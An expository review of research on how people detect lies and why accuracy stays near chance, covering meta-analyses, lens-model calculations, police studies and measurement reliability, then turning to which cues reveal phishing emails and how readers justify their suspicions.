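Judges were most suspicious of people who seemed incompetent, though hardly anyone names incompetence as a sign of lying. Eye contact had a weaker link with suspicion than most of the 66 cues. The link for averted gaze was slightly above the median of 0.25, but 30 other cues had stronger links. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people do not seem to know which behaviours they use to judge whether someone is lying.

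That conclusion is a little too strong, because averted gaze does correlate with suspicion, though less than its reputation as a sign of lying would suggest. The same meta-analysis also includes 12 groups of speakers who deliberately acted out the typical nonverbal signs of lying, and this performance had a correlation of 0.38 with suspicion. The stereotype of a liar can evidently sway people when a speaker displays all of it at once, but other things seem to matter more in ordinary speech.

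Many of those other things are overall impressions, such as incompetence or ambivalence, and nobody had studied which behaviours create them. A speaker who looks away may seem unsure, so a judge who says "she wouldn't look at me" may be naming one behaviour behind the impression that swayed them. But this can't fully justify the stated reason, because the figures in the table are simple correlations, which already include any influence gaze has through an impression, and gaze is still only a modest cue. The impressions are also hard to interpret. Someone who rates a speaker as incompetent and someone who rates the same speaker as dishonest may both be expressing a general dislike, in which case the incompetence rating would mostly repeat the verdict rather than help explain it.

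### Whether people use the wrong cues

In their second meta-analysis, Hartwig and Bond compared each cue's link to lying with its link to suspicion, using the 57 cues for which they had good enough data on both. The correlation across cues was 0.59, so cues with a stronger link to lying also tended to have a stronger link to suspicion.

The cues' links with suspicion were much stronger than their links with lying, averaging about 0.25 in size compared with 0.09. Hartwig and Bond describe this as judges overestimating the cues. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a judge watching a stranger has little else to go on, while a person's decision to lie depends on many things that don't show in their behaviour. When the researchers scaled the suspicion figures down by the overall ratio, only arm movement still differed significantly between suspicion and lying. Judges suspected people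 who moved their arms more, but liars moved their arms slightly less, though the estimate for liars comes from only 52 people.

The two sets of figures came largely from different studies, which might have differed in other ways. The third meta-analysis therefore used only studies that had measured both for the same speakers. Across 25 such groups, the combined correlation was 0.72. Individual correlations ranged from −0.68 to 0.97, but 22 were positive. Judges were also more accurate in the studies where the cues that swayed them were closer to the valid ones.

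People's judgments seem to follow the valid cues better than the explanation they give most often does. Someone can tell a researcher that liars look away, but react to a thin and implausible story when judging an actual liar. Hartwig and Bond suggest that hearing mostly true statements over a lifetime gives people a feel for what real memories sound like. They call this idea speculative.

The comparison puts stated beliefs at some disadvantage. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so someone who says "eye contact" may also know that liars give fewer details. When Bogaard and colleagues asked specifically about 28 features of what people say, the answers agreed with research better than the usual beliefs about body language did. Hartwig and Bond also never calculated a correlation between stated beliefs and valid cues to compare with their 0.59. Intuitive judgments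 also involve serious mistakes. The cue that sways people most, seeming incompetent, had almost no relation to lying in the three small studies that tested it.

### Why accuracy stays low

If people mostly respond to the right cues, their poor accuracy needs another explanation. The fourth meta-analysis looked for one with the lens model. From 59 groups of speakers, Hartwig and Bond estimated the predictability of deception at 0.36. From 30 groups, they estimated the predictability of judgments at 0.63. An earlier review had put accuracy, as a correlation, at 0.21. Matching then follows by division:

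matching = 0.21 / (0.36 × 0.63) = 0.93.

Changing one number at a time shows what would help.

| Change | Calculation | Accuracy (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Perfect matching | 0.36 × 0.63 × 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Perfectly predictable judgments | 0.36 × 1.00 × 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Cues as informative as in other fields | 0.80 × 0.63 × 0.93 | 0.47 |

Teaching people to weigh the cues perfectly would barely improve their accuracy. The 0.80 in the last row is the average Karelaia and Hogarth found across 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, so cues to lying are unusually poor. Matching in those studies averaged only 0.80. On these figures, people choose cues better when judging lies than when judging most other things, but they are still less accurate.

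The calculation fits the poor results of training courses. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, lessons on real cues made people slightly better at detecting lies, but so did lessons on bogus ones. They recommend changing the interview instead, so that lying produces clearer signs. In one of Hartwig's experiments, some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase and others touched the briefcase innocently. When interviewers began by revealing that they had found the person's fingerprints, both groups gave plausible explanations, and observers could not tell them apart. When interviewers asked about the briefcase without first mentioning the fingerprints, many of the thieves denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence.

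The third row of the table suggests that people could improve by applying their current cues more consistently, without finding better ones. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, argue that people struggle to combine many cues into one verdict and do better with a rule that ignores most of them. Such a rule could help partly by making judgments more consistent. This need not contradict Hartwig and Bond, whose equation leaves more room for improvement in consistency than in matching.

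### How firm the numbers are

The matching figure of 0.93 is the weakest part of the argument because nobody measured it. Hartwig and Bond calculated it from three averages, each from a different collection of studies, and these collections often coded different cues. A proper lens model uses the same cues and speakers throughout. The result also depends on which kind of average is used. The median predictability was 0.46 for deception and 0.61 for judgments, and with those figures matching falls to 0.75.

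The division also relies on the simple form of the lens equation, which leaves out any correlation between the two sets of errors. No study of lie detection had reported this correlation, so Hartwig and Bond borrowed a range of 0.02 to 0.06 from other fields. Matching is then between 0.73 and 0.86, but with an error correlation of 0.10 it would be only 0.61. It is therefore uncertain that people match the valid cues almost perfectly. The claim that weak cues limit accuracy is much safer, since even perfect matching would raise accuracy only to between 0.24 and 0.27 across the borrowed range.

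The cues may be even weaker than Hartwig and Bond assumed. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) used simulations to show how small studies and selective publication can inflate a cue's apparent strength. By Brennen and Magnussen's summary, a slight bias towards publishing positive findings could produce the existing literature even if people had no usable cues at all. Luke also found that the more often researchers had studied a cue, the less evidence there was that it worked. Timothy Levine, who studies deception, complains that researchers in this field overfit their models and seldom test them on new data.

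Leanne ten Brinke told UBC Magazine, in *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, that her team had predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy from a combination of facial expressions, number of words and tentative language. The findings did not hold up when she applied them to new cases to try to identify deceptive public appeals.

In the lens equation, if judgments are predictable at 0.63 and accuracy is 0.21, the predictability of deception must be at least 0.33, because matching is a correlation and cannot exceed 1. So if cues are much weaker than 0.36, as Luke's criticism suggests, either the accuracy figure is also inflated or judges are using something that nobody coded. The similarity between used and valid cues could also be partly an artefact. Researchers who have several ways to code a behaviour may tend to report the version that fits common sense, which would make published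 cues to lying look more like the cues that ordinary judges use.

### Averages over many judges

Hartwig and Bond also pooled the judges, which matters more for the study of stated reasons than any of the statistical problems above. In the median study, 88 people judged 16 speakers. Researchers often correlated the cues with the average rating, or with the percentage of judges who thought a speaker was lying. Averaging removes individual quirks and makes a group look more accurate than its members. On an even mix of lies and truths, a single judge who gets 54% of verdicts right has an accuracy correlation of only about 0.08, and one with a correlation of 0.21 would get about 60% right.

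Pooling judges' ratings can also hide cues that individuals use. Suppose liars give fewer details, and gaze is unrelated to either lying or detail. Two judges both suspect people who give few details, but one also suspects people who look away, and the other suspects people who stare. If each judge gives detail and gaze equal weight, each has a matching score of 0.71. Averaging their ratings cancels out the effects of gaze and raises the matching score to 1.00. Gaze then appears to have influenced neither judge, although both would be right to say that it had.

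An earlier review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij concluded that people infer deception from averted gaze and also from excessive eye contact. Some judges could therefore rely heavily on eye contact but in opposite ways, and their judgments would partly cancel out in the pooled correlation of −0.15. Nobody knows how many such judges there are, but the pooled correlation can't establish that a particular person who cites eye contact is mistaken about their own judgment.

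Testing that requires beliefs and judgments from the same people. Hudson, Vrij and colleagues (2020), in *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder*, asked 285 people to rate how strongly various features of a statement indicated honesty or deception. They then had them read four pairs of transcripts. In each pair, one person gave two accounts of a memorable event, a week apart. The participants judged whether each pair was true and rated it for detail, consistency and several related features. Their verdicts were right 51% of the time.

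The researchers estimated how closely each participant's verdicts followed each feature and compared this with the participant's stated belief. Across six features, no correlation was larger than 0.17 in size. Hudson and colleagues concluded that people lack insight into the cues they use, but the study would have had trouble detecting such insight. Four verdicts per person give a very rough picture of anyone's habits, compared with the 100 choices that Morris and colleagues collected. Hudson's participants also rated general beliefs at the start and never said what had swayed them in a particular case.

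### When "consistency" means opposite things

Even a reason that many people share can be hard to interpret. In an experiment by Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall, which Hudson and colleagues describe, 125 people watched three recorded interrogations of the same suspect. When asked to justify their verdicts, 78 cited consistency, the most common reason. Of these, 38 said the suspect's statements were consistent over time and 40 said they were inconsistent.

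These judges seem to have agreed that honest people keep their stories straight, but they disagreed about whether this suspect had done so. Some may have noticed what stayed the same between interrogations, and others what changed. Some may have reached a verdict first and then described the statements to fit it, much as people in the choice blindness experiments described a face they had not chosen. The counts alone can't separate these explanations.

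Hudson's own study suggests that ordinary readers mean something looser by consistency than researchers do. Trained coders counted the details that a speaker repeated, left out, added or contradicted in the second account. Readers' ratings did not agree with the coders' counts of repetitions, omissions or contradictions. But readers' overall sense of consistency was strongly related to their own impressions of how much the speaker had repeated (0.64) or contradicted (−0.73). They applied the idea coherently but perceived the accounts differently from the coders.

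This makes self-insight hard to measure. A researcher who regresses verdicts on the coders' counts could find no effect of consistency and conclude that people who cited it were wrong about what swayed them. With the readers' own ratings, the researcher would find a strong effect, as Hudson and colleagues did. But that would not prove insight, because readers who already distrust an account may rate it as less consistent as a result.

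Consistency is a poor cue to honesty. Hudson and colleagues cite research showing that liars and honest people are about equally consistent across repeated interviews, and that where they differ, liars tend to be more consistent. Honest people forget some details and remember others later. But the readers' ratings of consistency helped predict which accounts were true, even though their verdicts did not. The study used only 16 pairs of accounts, so this result may just reflect those accounts.

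For someone who has to act on a stated reason, "the story was inconsistent" is only a little more useful than "I didn't believe it". But a judge who quotes two sentences that can't both be true gives a reason that others can check.

### How people remember catching lies

People's own experience of catching lies also conflicts with the signs they name. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 to recall a lie they had detected, the students rarely described shifty behaviour. They had usually found out much later, from another person, physical evidence, a confession or a contradiction with something they already knew. Masip and Herrero (2015), in *Police Detection of Deception*, asked police officers and members of the public how lies can be detected, and both groups mostly named behaviour. When asked how they had discovered a lie in the past, both groups mostly named outside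 information.

The two questions also differed in scope, since the first was general and the second concerned a single lie. Sánchez and Masip (2020) dealt with this in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* by varying the second question. They asked 70 students how lies can be detected, and then asked each student about one lie they had caught, several lies they had caught, or how they generally caught lies in daily life. In all three versions, students mentioned outside information more often and behaviour less often than when stating their beliefs. Among the 26 who described a single lie, the share mentioning outside information rose from 19% to 73%. In the same group, 42% had listed physiological measurements, such as a polygraph test, as a way to detect lies, but none of them recalled catching a lie that way.

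However, behaviour was still the more common answer even for remembered lies, unlike in all the earlier studies. In the single-lie group, the share mentioning it fell only from 100% to 81%. Sánchez and Masip think many of the students, most of whom were studying criminology, conscientiously reported everything that made them suspicious as well as what finally exposed the lie.

One student, for instance, described a friend who gave vague answers about a doctor's visit and kept changing the subject. The student asked the friend's sister, who said that doctors were testing the friend for cancer, and the friend later admitted having hidden it. The friend's evasiveness prompted the student to ask, but the sister's answer exposed the deception. If asked on the first day to explain their distrust, the student would have truthfully cited the friend's behaviour.

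People's memories of lies they detected are a biased sample. Someone who suspects a lie because of a person's manner, but never confirms it, has no detected lie to recall, so the lies people remember detecting are bound to involve outside evidence often. The studies can't show how often behaviour alone led people to a correct suspicion, or how often it led them to suspect someone honest. They do show that people's general beliefs about how to detect lies leave out much of what has worked for them.

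In most laboratory experiments, judges watch or read a stranger's statement and have to decide immediately, with nobody to ask and nothing to check. The 54% accuracy figure applies to people in that position. Sánchez and Masip cite several experiments in which judges did better when they had information about the context, and Brennen and Magnussen advise police interviewers to look for contradictions between a statement and independent evidence instead of relying on a suspect's manner. Someone who says "the sister told me something different" has given a reason based on such a contradiction, and a colleague can check it by ringing the sister.

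## Whether people who name better cues catch more lies

To test the link between reasons and accuracy directly, researchers ask people about cues to deception, have them judge a set of true and false statements, and check whether those who named better cues judged more statements correctly. They have run such tests with students, police officers and online volunteers. In a few of the tests, people who named better cues were more accurate, but most of the correlations are close to zero.

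### Beliefs about what liars say

Bogaard and Meijer (2017), in *Self‐Reported Beliefs About Verbal Cues Correlate with Deception‐Detection Performance*, asked police officers and undergraduates for their beliefs about 17 verbal cues, such as how much detail a story contains. Participants then rated the credibility of eight personal accounts on a 10-point scale. Those with more correct beliefs gave true accounts higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.19. How correct their beliefs were had no relation to how they rated the false accounts.

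In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) repeated the test with 246 people and registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. They recorded 14 speakers, each telling one true and one invented story about a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. Participants first said whether liars show each of the 17 cues more often than honest people, less often or equally often. Each participant then watched, heard or read four true and four false accounts. They rated each account's credibility and, unlike in the earlier study, also had to call it truthful or deceptive.

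| Correlation of correct beliefs with | True accounts | False accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility ratings, 2017 | 0.19 | no relation |
| Credibility ratings, 2026 | 0.136 | 0.009 |
| Share of verdicts correct, 2026 | 0.119 | −0.029 |

The abstract of the 2026 paper is more favourable than these results. It reports a small association between correct beliefs and accuracy on true accounts, but the correlation of 0.119 was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). The correlation with credibility ratings was significant (p = 0.033), but would not have been after adjusting for the four correlations tested. Even if that correlation is real, beliefs account for less than 2% of the variation in how people rated true accounts.

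The abstract also describes true accounts separately from false ones, but catching lies requires telling the two apart. Based on the published figures, the correlation between correct beliefs and the total number of correct verdicts would be between 0.06 and 0.09, depending on how scores on true and false accounts were related.

As a group, the participants also couldn't tell the true accounts from the false ones, so there was no overall ability for their beliefs to predict. They correctly judged 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the false ones, which is 49% overall and a d′ of about −0.06. On average, they rated the lies as slightly more credible than the truths. Some participants could still have had real skill if others reliably got things backwards, because the two groups would cancel out in the average. Otherwise, nobody in the study could tell these truths from these lies.

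Bogaard and colleagues suggest that correct beliefs help only with true accounts because most valid verbal cues are signs of honesty, while lies vary more and have no common profile. This is plausible, but someone who knows that honest accounts tend to be detailed should also become more suspicious of an account with few details. People with more correct beliefs may just be more trusting, but then they should have given the lies higher ratings too, and they did not. The gap between 0.136 and 0.009 may also be due to chance.

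Few participants knew much about the cues. They averaged 5.48 correct answers out of 17, while choosing at random among the three options would give 5.67. As a group, they recognised only two of the ten valid cues, coherence and contradictions. The researchers also took the correct answers from earlier studies of other people's lies. If the honest speakers in this set gave no more detail than the liars, correctly believing that liars usually give less detail would not have helped a participant.

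However, Bogaard and colleagues cite work by Ulatowska and by Reinhard and colleagues, who found that students and personnel professionals with better knowledge of cues made more accurate judgments. Those studies asked about nonverbal as well as verbal cues.

### Police officers watching real cases

The best evidence that people who are better at detecting lies name better cues comes from Mann, Vrij and Bull's *Detecting true lies* (2004). They showed 99 police officers clips of suspects in real police interviews and asked them what cues they had used. Officers who mentioned the suspect's story, such as contradictions in it, tended to be more accurate, and those who mentioned gaze or fidgeting tended to be less accurate. Vrij, in *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve*, adds that the test used 54 truths and lies and the officers were right 65% of the time. Officers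 did worse the more they endorsed the signs of lying that police manuals teach.

This correlation does not show that paying attention to the story made the officers more accurate. Officers who considered themselves more experienced at interviewing suspects were also more accurate. Experience might teach an officer to talk about contradictions and separately improve their judgment in ways they can't describe. The same study provides some evidence of such unreported skill. Wright and Wheatcroft (2017) point out in *Police officers' beliefs about, and use of, cues to deception* that the better lie detectors were more likely to suspect people who gestured less with their hands, although few officers named this cue. Other research has found that liars do gesture less.

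Wright and Wheatcroft ran a similar test with 69 British police officers and did not find the same link. The officers watched 32 videos of people appealing for help with a missing or murdered relative. In half the cases, a court later convicted the speaker of involvement in the relative's death or disappearance. The officers skipped any case they recognised and were right 72% of the time on average, with individual scores from 56% to 91%.

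At the end, the officers described in their own words which cues they had used most. Then, for each of 22 listed cues, they said whether they had used it and whether they took it as a sign of honesty or of deception. This list avoided a weakness of Bogaard's studies, because earlier research had found that all 22 cues distinguished the honest from the deceptive speakers in these videos.

Wright and Wheatcroft compared the 37 officers who scored above average with the 32 who scored below. The groups averaged 78% and 65% accuracy, but did not differ significantly in how often they named any type of cue, either in their own words or from the list. The correlation between accuracy and correctly citing averted gaze, which was a valid cue in these videos, was 0.01.

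The similarity of the officers' answers may be part of the explanation. All 69 said they had used fake emotion as a sign of deception, so this answer could not separate good lie detectors from poor ones. At least half of the officers reported using every cue on the list correctly. People may also tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether they noticed something as obviously relevant as fake emotion.

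The officers' verdicts did seem to follow some of the valid cues. For each video, Wright and Wheatcroft counted how many of these cues pointed the right way and correlated the count with the share of officers who judged the speaker correctly. The correlation was 0.53 for cues to emotion, 0.48 for general impressions such as seeming creepy or normal, and 0.41 for tone of voice. It was only 0.13 for gaze, even though 86% of the officers had mentioned eyes in their own words. As a group, the officers apparently used good cues, but their individual reports did not show who used them best. Three of the most accurate officers said afterwards that they had looked for mismatches between a speaker's words, voice and behaviour, and for departures from how they expected a person to act, both of which a count of separate cues would miss.

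The two police studies may also have found different results because the officers saw different material. A suspect in an interview gives an account of events that an officer can check for contradictions, while a relative making a public appeal often gives no account at all. The appeals therefore largely lacked the cue that distinguished the better officers in Mann's study. If so, a good reason for distrusting a suspect may not help officers judge a televised appeal.

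### Short videos and interview transcripts

In *The Dimensions of Deception Detection*, Hamlin, Wright and colleagues asked 215 people recruited online to judge 26 videos, each 8 to 20 seconds long, of students talking about subjects such as a past holiday or a future plan. Participants then rated how important each of 39 cues had been to their judgments, and said whether they had taken it as a sign of lying or honesty.

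The answers fell into two broad groups, one mostly about nervous behaviour and the other about detail and involvement. Neither was related to d′. Only two of the 39 individual cues, a delay before answering and an uncertain voice, correlated significantly with accuracy, and people who said they relied on them did worse. Chance alone would produce about two significant results among 39 cues, so these correlations are weak evidence that either cue misled anyone.

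Participants in that study were right 53% of the time. Hamlin and colleagues suggest that accuracy so close to chance probably left little for any cue to predict. The same problem affected Bogaard's 2026 study, but it can't explain the null result among Wright and Wheatcroft's officers, who scored 72%.

Izotovas, Vrij and Strömwall (2020) compared individual reasons rather than people. They gave each of 92 volunteers transcripts of two interviews held two weeks apart with the same person, who had watched a video of a staged break-in and either described it honestly or lied about it. Half the volunteers had received advice about which cues to use. Each volunteer made a single judgment and explained what had influenced it. The researchers then classified each reason as reliable or unreliable based on earlier research.

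| Type of reason | Times given | With a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 27 | 17 (63%) |
| Unreliable | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| Unknown | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Accuracy was 13 percentage points higher with reliable reasons than with unreliable ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.237). Izotovas and colleagues concluded that people who gave reliable reasons were no more accurate, but the numbers are too small to support that. They are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of 8 points to an advantage of 34. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all 124 reasons as independent, although they came from only 92 volunteers. Accuracy was highest with the reasons that nobody could classify, which is a good indication that such small counts can establish little.

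Whether a reason counted as reliable also depended on the verdict. Citing a lot of detail was a reliable reason for judging someone honest but an unreliable one for judging them a liar. Of the 27 reliable reasons, 24 supported a verdict of honesty. In the other three, a volunteer called someone a liar because of a lack of detail, so the study had almost no good reasons for suspicion to test. This imbalance fits Bogaard's suggestion that what people can usefully know about verbal cues is mostly how honest people talk.

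### How little people differ in skill

Named cues can predict who is good at detecting lies only if some people are better at it than others. Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, combined 247 samples and found that almost all the differences in people's scores came from chance. After correcting for chance, they estimated that the standard deviation of people's real ability was less than one percentage point. People differed more in how readily they believed others than in how well they detected lies.

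Luck can make equally skilled people look very different on a short test. If everyone has the same probability p of judging each statement correctly, the standard deviation of their scores on n statements is

√[p(1 − p) / n].

If people judge eight statements and have a 54% chance of being right about each, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. About one person in five would get at least six right and could easily pass for a talented lie detector.

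The same formula gives the spread that luck alone would produce in the studies above.

| Study and test | Mean accuracy | Actual standard deviation | Standard deviation from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogaard and colleagues, 4 true accounts | 59% | 27.3 points | 24.6 points |
| Bogaard and colleagues, 4 false accounts | 38% | 26.7 points | 24.3 points |
| Hamlin and colleagues, 26 videos | 53% | 9.6 points | 9.8 points |
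| Wright and Wheatcroft, 32 videos | 72% | 8.2 points | 7.9 points |

In Hamlin's and Wright's studies, people's overall scores varied about as much as they would have if everyone had been equally skilled. Wright and Wheatcroft's good and poor lie detectors may therefore have differed mostly in luck. If so, there is no reason to expect the two groups to name different cues. The formula for chance variation assumes that all the videos were equally hard, which somewhat overstates the effect of luck, so small differences in skill remain possible.

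Bogaard's scores varied a little more than they would by luck, but true and false accounts were scored separately, so the scores also reflect how trusting each person is. Hamlin's results show the same pattern. Scores on the 13 true videos had a standard deviation of 16.7 points, compared with 13.7 expected from luck, but the excess disappears when true and false videos are combined. This fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that people differ in how much they trust but hardly at all in how well they tell lies from truths.

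Bond and DePaulo studied people judging strangers without special aids, so their estimate may not apply to every kind of deception. Mann's officers judged suspects who had a lot to lose, could check their stories for contradictions, and took a longer test than participants in any of the other studies. All three would make differences in skill easier to detect, and may partly explain why Mann's study found a link.

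### How a real link can look tiny

Errors in measurement make correlations look smaller than they are. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from stable differences between people, as opposed to luck and other errors. It runs from 0 to 1. The expected correlation between two imperfect scores is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of cue score × reliability of accuracy score).

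Suppose that the quality of the cues people name has a true correlation of 0.5 with their ability to detect lies, which would be a strong link by the standards of psychology. Suppose also that the cue questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and the lie detection test a reliability of 0.1. Then

0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.1) = 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13.

A strong link would thus appear as a correlation of 0.13, about the size of Bogaard's results for true accounts. Even with 246 participants, a correlation of that size would be statistically significant only a little over half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 460 participants. With Wright and Wheatcroft's 69 officers, it would be about 20%.

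The result depends heavily on the reliabilities, which are assumptions here. The table keeps the true correlation at 0.5 throughout.

| Reliability of cue score | Reliability of accuracy score | Expected observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

The value of 0.35 is an approximate reliability for the 17-cue questionnaire in Bogaard's 2026 study. It comes from Kuder–Richardson 21, a standard formula that uses only the number of questions and the mean and spread of the scores. The formula tends to underestimate reliability, but many participants were probably guessing. People's reports of the cues they used may be unreliable too. Hamlin and colleagues had 34 other people rate their use of cues after each of 13 videos and again at the end, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of only 0.51.

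An eight-statement test would have a reliability of 0.003 if people's real abilities had a standard deviation of one percentage point, the upper end of Bond and DePaulo's estimate. On that assumption, even 0.1 is far too high, and no study of a realistic size could use such a short test to detect a link between naming better cues and catching more lies.

Longer tests would make the correlation easier to detect. If a test of eight statements has a reliability of 0.1, one with 72 similar statements would have a reliability of 0.5, and the expected correlation would rise from 0.13 to 0.30. A study with about 85 participants would then have a good chance of detecting it. But participants might get tired or bored judging 72 statements and become less consistent.

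Dividing Bogaard's correlation of 0.119 by 0.26 to correct for low reliability gives an estimated true correlation of 0.45, but it also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.01 to 0.24, so the corrected interval runs from −0.02 to 0.91. The data fit no link between having better beliefs and recognising honesty about as well as they fit a nearly perfect one. Low reliability can explain why a real link would be hard to see, but it isn't evidence that one exists, because a true correlation of zero would also produce observed correlations close to zero, whatever the reliabilities.

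A real link might also have little practical value. Suppose an employer could measure perfectly how good people's named cues are, and hired someone one standard deviation above average. If the true correlation with ability were 0.5 and the standard deviation of ability were one percentage point, that person would on average get 54.5% of verdicts right instead of 54%, or one more correct verdict in every 200. A gain this small is not surprising, given how weak Hartwig and Bond estimated valid cues to be. The same choice would help more only where people differ more in skill, as Mann's officers may have when they judged suspects' stories.

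## The reasons people give for suspecting phishing, and whether they are sound

An email can offer much stronger cues than a stranger's story because it stays on the screen and some of its cues are facts a reader can check. An attacker can make a link look like a bank's address, but the link has to lead to a site the attacker controls. On a computer, the reader can see the destination by resting the mouse on the link. "The link doesn't go to the bank" is therefore a good reason for distrust, and a colleague can verify it in seconds.

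### Which cues separate phishing from genuine mail

In *Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues*, Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues (2015) collected 13 cues from earlier research and had five experts rate 50 real emails, half of them phishing, on each cue. The experts were four psychologists and one person with a doctorate in information security. The table shows the experts' average ratings for nine of the cues, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and correlations calculated from the published test statistics.

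| Statement | Phishing emails | Genuine emails | Correlation with phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The links are legitimate | 2.01 | 4.16 | −0.89 |
| It appears to be from the claimed sender | 3.07 | 4.40 | −0.66 |
| It is personalised | 1.47 | 3.18 | −0.63 |
| The message is consistent | 4.08 | 4.54 | −0.44 |
| It has spelling or grammar irregularities | 2.35 | 1.62 | 0.40 |
| It is urgent | 2.98 | 2.44 | 0.35 |
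| It looks legitimate visually | 3.49 | 3.90 | −0.21 |
| The organisation is familiar | 3.92 | 3.93 | 0.00 |
| It has copyright or legal notices | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

The first five cues differed significantly between phishing and genuine emails after adjustment for 13 comparisons, and urgency narrowly missed significance. Visual polish, familiarity and legal notices did not distinguish the two, probably because attackers can copy a company's logo and small print, and prefer to impersonate companies that people know.

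Cues to lying, by comparison, had an average correlation of about 0.09 with actual lying. But the ratings probably overstate how well links and senders reveal phishing. An expert who agrees that an email's links are legitimate has already judged the email, perhaps from its other features. An employee who can't read a link address would also learn much less from it than these experts did.

Language errors were only a moderate cue even in 2015. Experts tended to disagree that phishing emails contained irregularities, with an average rating of 2.35, below the middle of the scale.

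### What people say they went by

In *Clicking on Phishing Hyperlinks*, Ribeiro, Cardoso and Guedes (2026) showed two phishing and two genuine emails to 449 people recruited through the University of Porto and social media. For each email, respondents said whether they would open the link, then ticked their reasons on a list. They said they would not open the link 812 times for phishing emails and 392 times for genuine ones.

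| Reason for refusing | Share of phishing refusals | Share of genuine refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The email looks illegitimate | 67% | 31% |
| Careless writing | 47% | 10% |
| The subject seems illegitimate | 44% | 19% |
| No connection with the sender | 18% | 54% |
| Never opens links in emails | 16% | 32% |
| Doesn't know the sender | 8% | 30% |

The most common reason people gave for refusing a phishing link was that the email looked illegitimate, which mostly restates their conclusion. Careless writing is a more specific reason, and people cited it far more often for phishing emails than for genuine ones. However, the researchers had chosen two phishing emails with language errors and two genuine emails without any, so the reason was bound to look sound in this survey. Some people also saw what they expected to see in the writing. They cited careless writing in 38 refusals of genuine emails,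 and careful writing in 14 of the 86 decisions to open a phishing link.

Having no connection with the sender is a sensible reason to ignore an email, but people in this survey gave that reason more often for genuine emails than for phishing. Its value as evidence of phishing depends on the reader. A bank's warning about "your account" is highly suspicious to someone who has no account there, but a customer of the bank can infer very little from it.

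The list did not include the sender's address or the link's destination, so the survey can't show how often people would have named these stronger cues. Respondents could add reasons in their own words, and 25 did so when refusing the second phishing email. Of these, 15 objected to the sender's address, and one pointed out that its domain was not the company's official one. People may therefore know more about valid cues than the ranking in the table suggests. Respondents also knew the survey was about phishing, which may explain why they refused 44% of the genuine links.

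People can draw opposite conclusions from a free gift, just as they do from urgency. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent 112 Harvard participants simulated phishing emails offering a Starbucks gift card, then asked why they had or hadn't clicked. Some clicked because they wanted the card, while others refused because they thought the company would never give things away.

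Every email in that experiment was phishing, so the results can't show whether suspicion of gifts helps people tell phishing from genuine offers. The researchers also didn't ask those who hadn't clicked what was suspicious until about a week after the emails went out. Eight participants said the sender's address was strange, but Heiding and colleagues suspected that some had checked it only after being asked. Someone who reopens an email to answer such a question may report a valid cue that had no part in the original decision.

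### Naming the right cue and misreading it

Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar (2021), in *Falling for Phishing*, had 19 students think aloud while reading 12 emails addressed to a fictional person, to capture their reasons before they had a decision to defend. In a pilot, the researchers first asked how legitimate each email seemed, but people decided with little thought and then looked for justifications. The researchers asked instead how it felt to receive the email.

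All 19 students considered the sender and the links, the two most valid cues in Parsons's ratings, but many misread them. One trusted an address because it contained ".org", and another felt safe because the address began with "no-reply". *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar, 2024), which appears to reanalyse the same sessions, describes a student who found an address "a bit dodgy" but trusted the displayed name, PayPal, even though an attacker can set that name to anything.

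Only seven students looked at where a link led, and none did so every time. One who had learned to hover over links did it 60% of the time. Some of those who looked accepted a link if the company's name appeared anywhere in the address. An attacker can put that name almost anywhere except in the domain, the part that identifies who controls the site.

"I checked the sender" is a weak reason for suspecting a message because it leaves out what the reader found, even though the sender is a strong cue. A useful reason includes that detail. For example, one student noticed that a sender's address used "rn" to imitate an "m", which anyone can confirm by looking at the address again.

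Other reasons were based on mistaken ideas about attackers. Students trusted long emails because they thought a scammer wouldn't bother to type so much, and one student trusted an email because it contained advice on spotting fakes. Parsons's experts had found that phishing and genuine emails did not differ significantly in how much security advice they contained.

The students all wanted to verify some emails before acting, but the safety of this depends on the method. Logging in to an account separately is a safe check, but replying to the email or ringing the number it gives may only reach the attacker. One student recognised a scam but still wanted to click its link to unsubscribe. A researcher who recorded only the click would wrongly conclude that this student had trusted the email.

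### Which cues move readers' verdicts

Parsons and colleagues also tried to find out which cues people use. They reanalysed an experiment in which 59 students, who didn't know it was about phishing, decided what to do with the same 50 emails. Keeping a genuine email or deleting a phishing email counted as correct. The researchers compared the students' accuracy on emails with and without each cue, and took a large difference as a sign that the cue had influenced decisions.

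The students did better on emails that looked professional (54% correct, against 44% for the others) and worse on urgent ones (42%, against 55%). Parsons and colleagues concluded that people often rely on poor cues. But these differences in accuracy don't measure how much people relied on each cue, because accuracy also depends on what share of the emails with that cue were phishing. Only two of the 17 personalised emails were phishing, compared with 23 of the other 33. The table shows how three made-up readers would score on these emails.

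| Reader | Correct on personalised emails | Correct on other emails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every email | 88% | 30% |
| Keeps 70% of emails at random | 65% | 42% |
| Keeps only personalised emails | 88% | 70% |
| The 59 students, on average | 67% | 44% |

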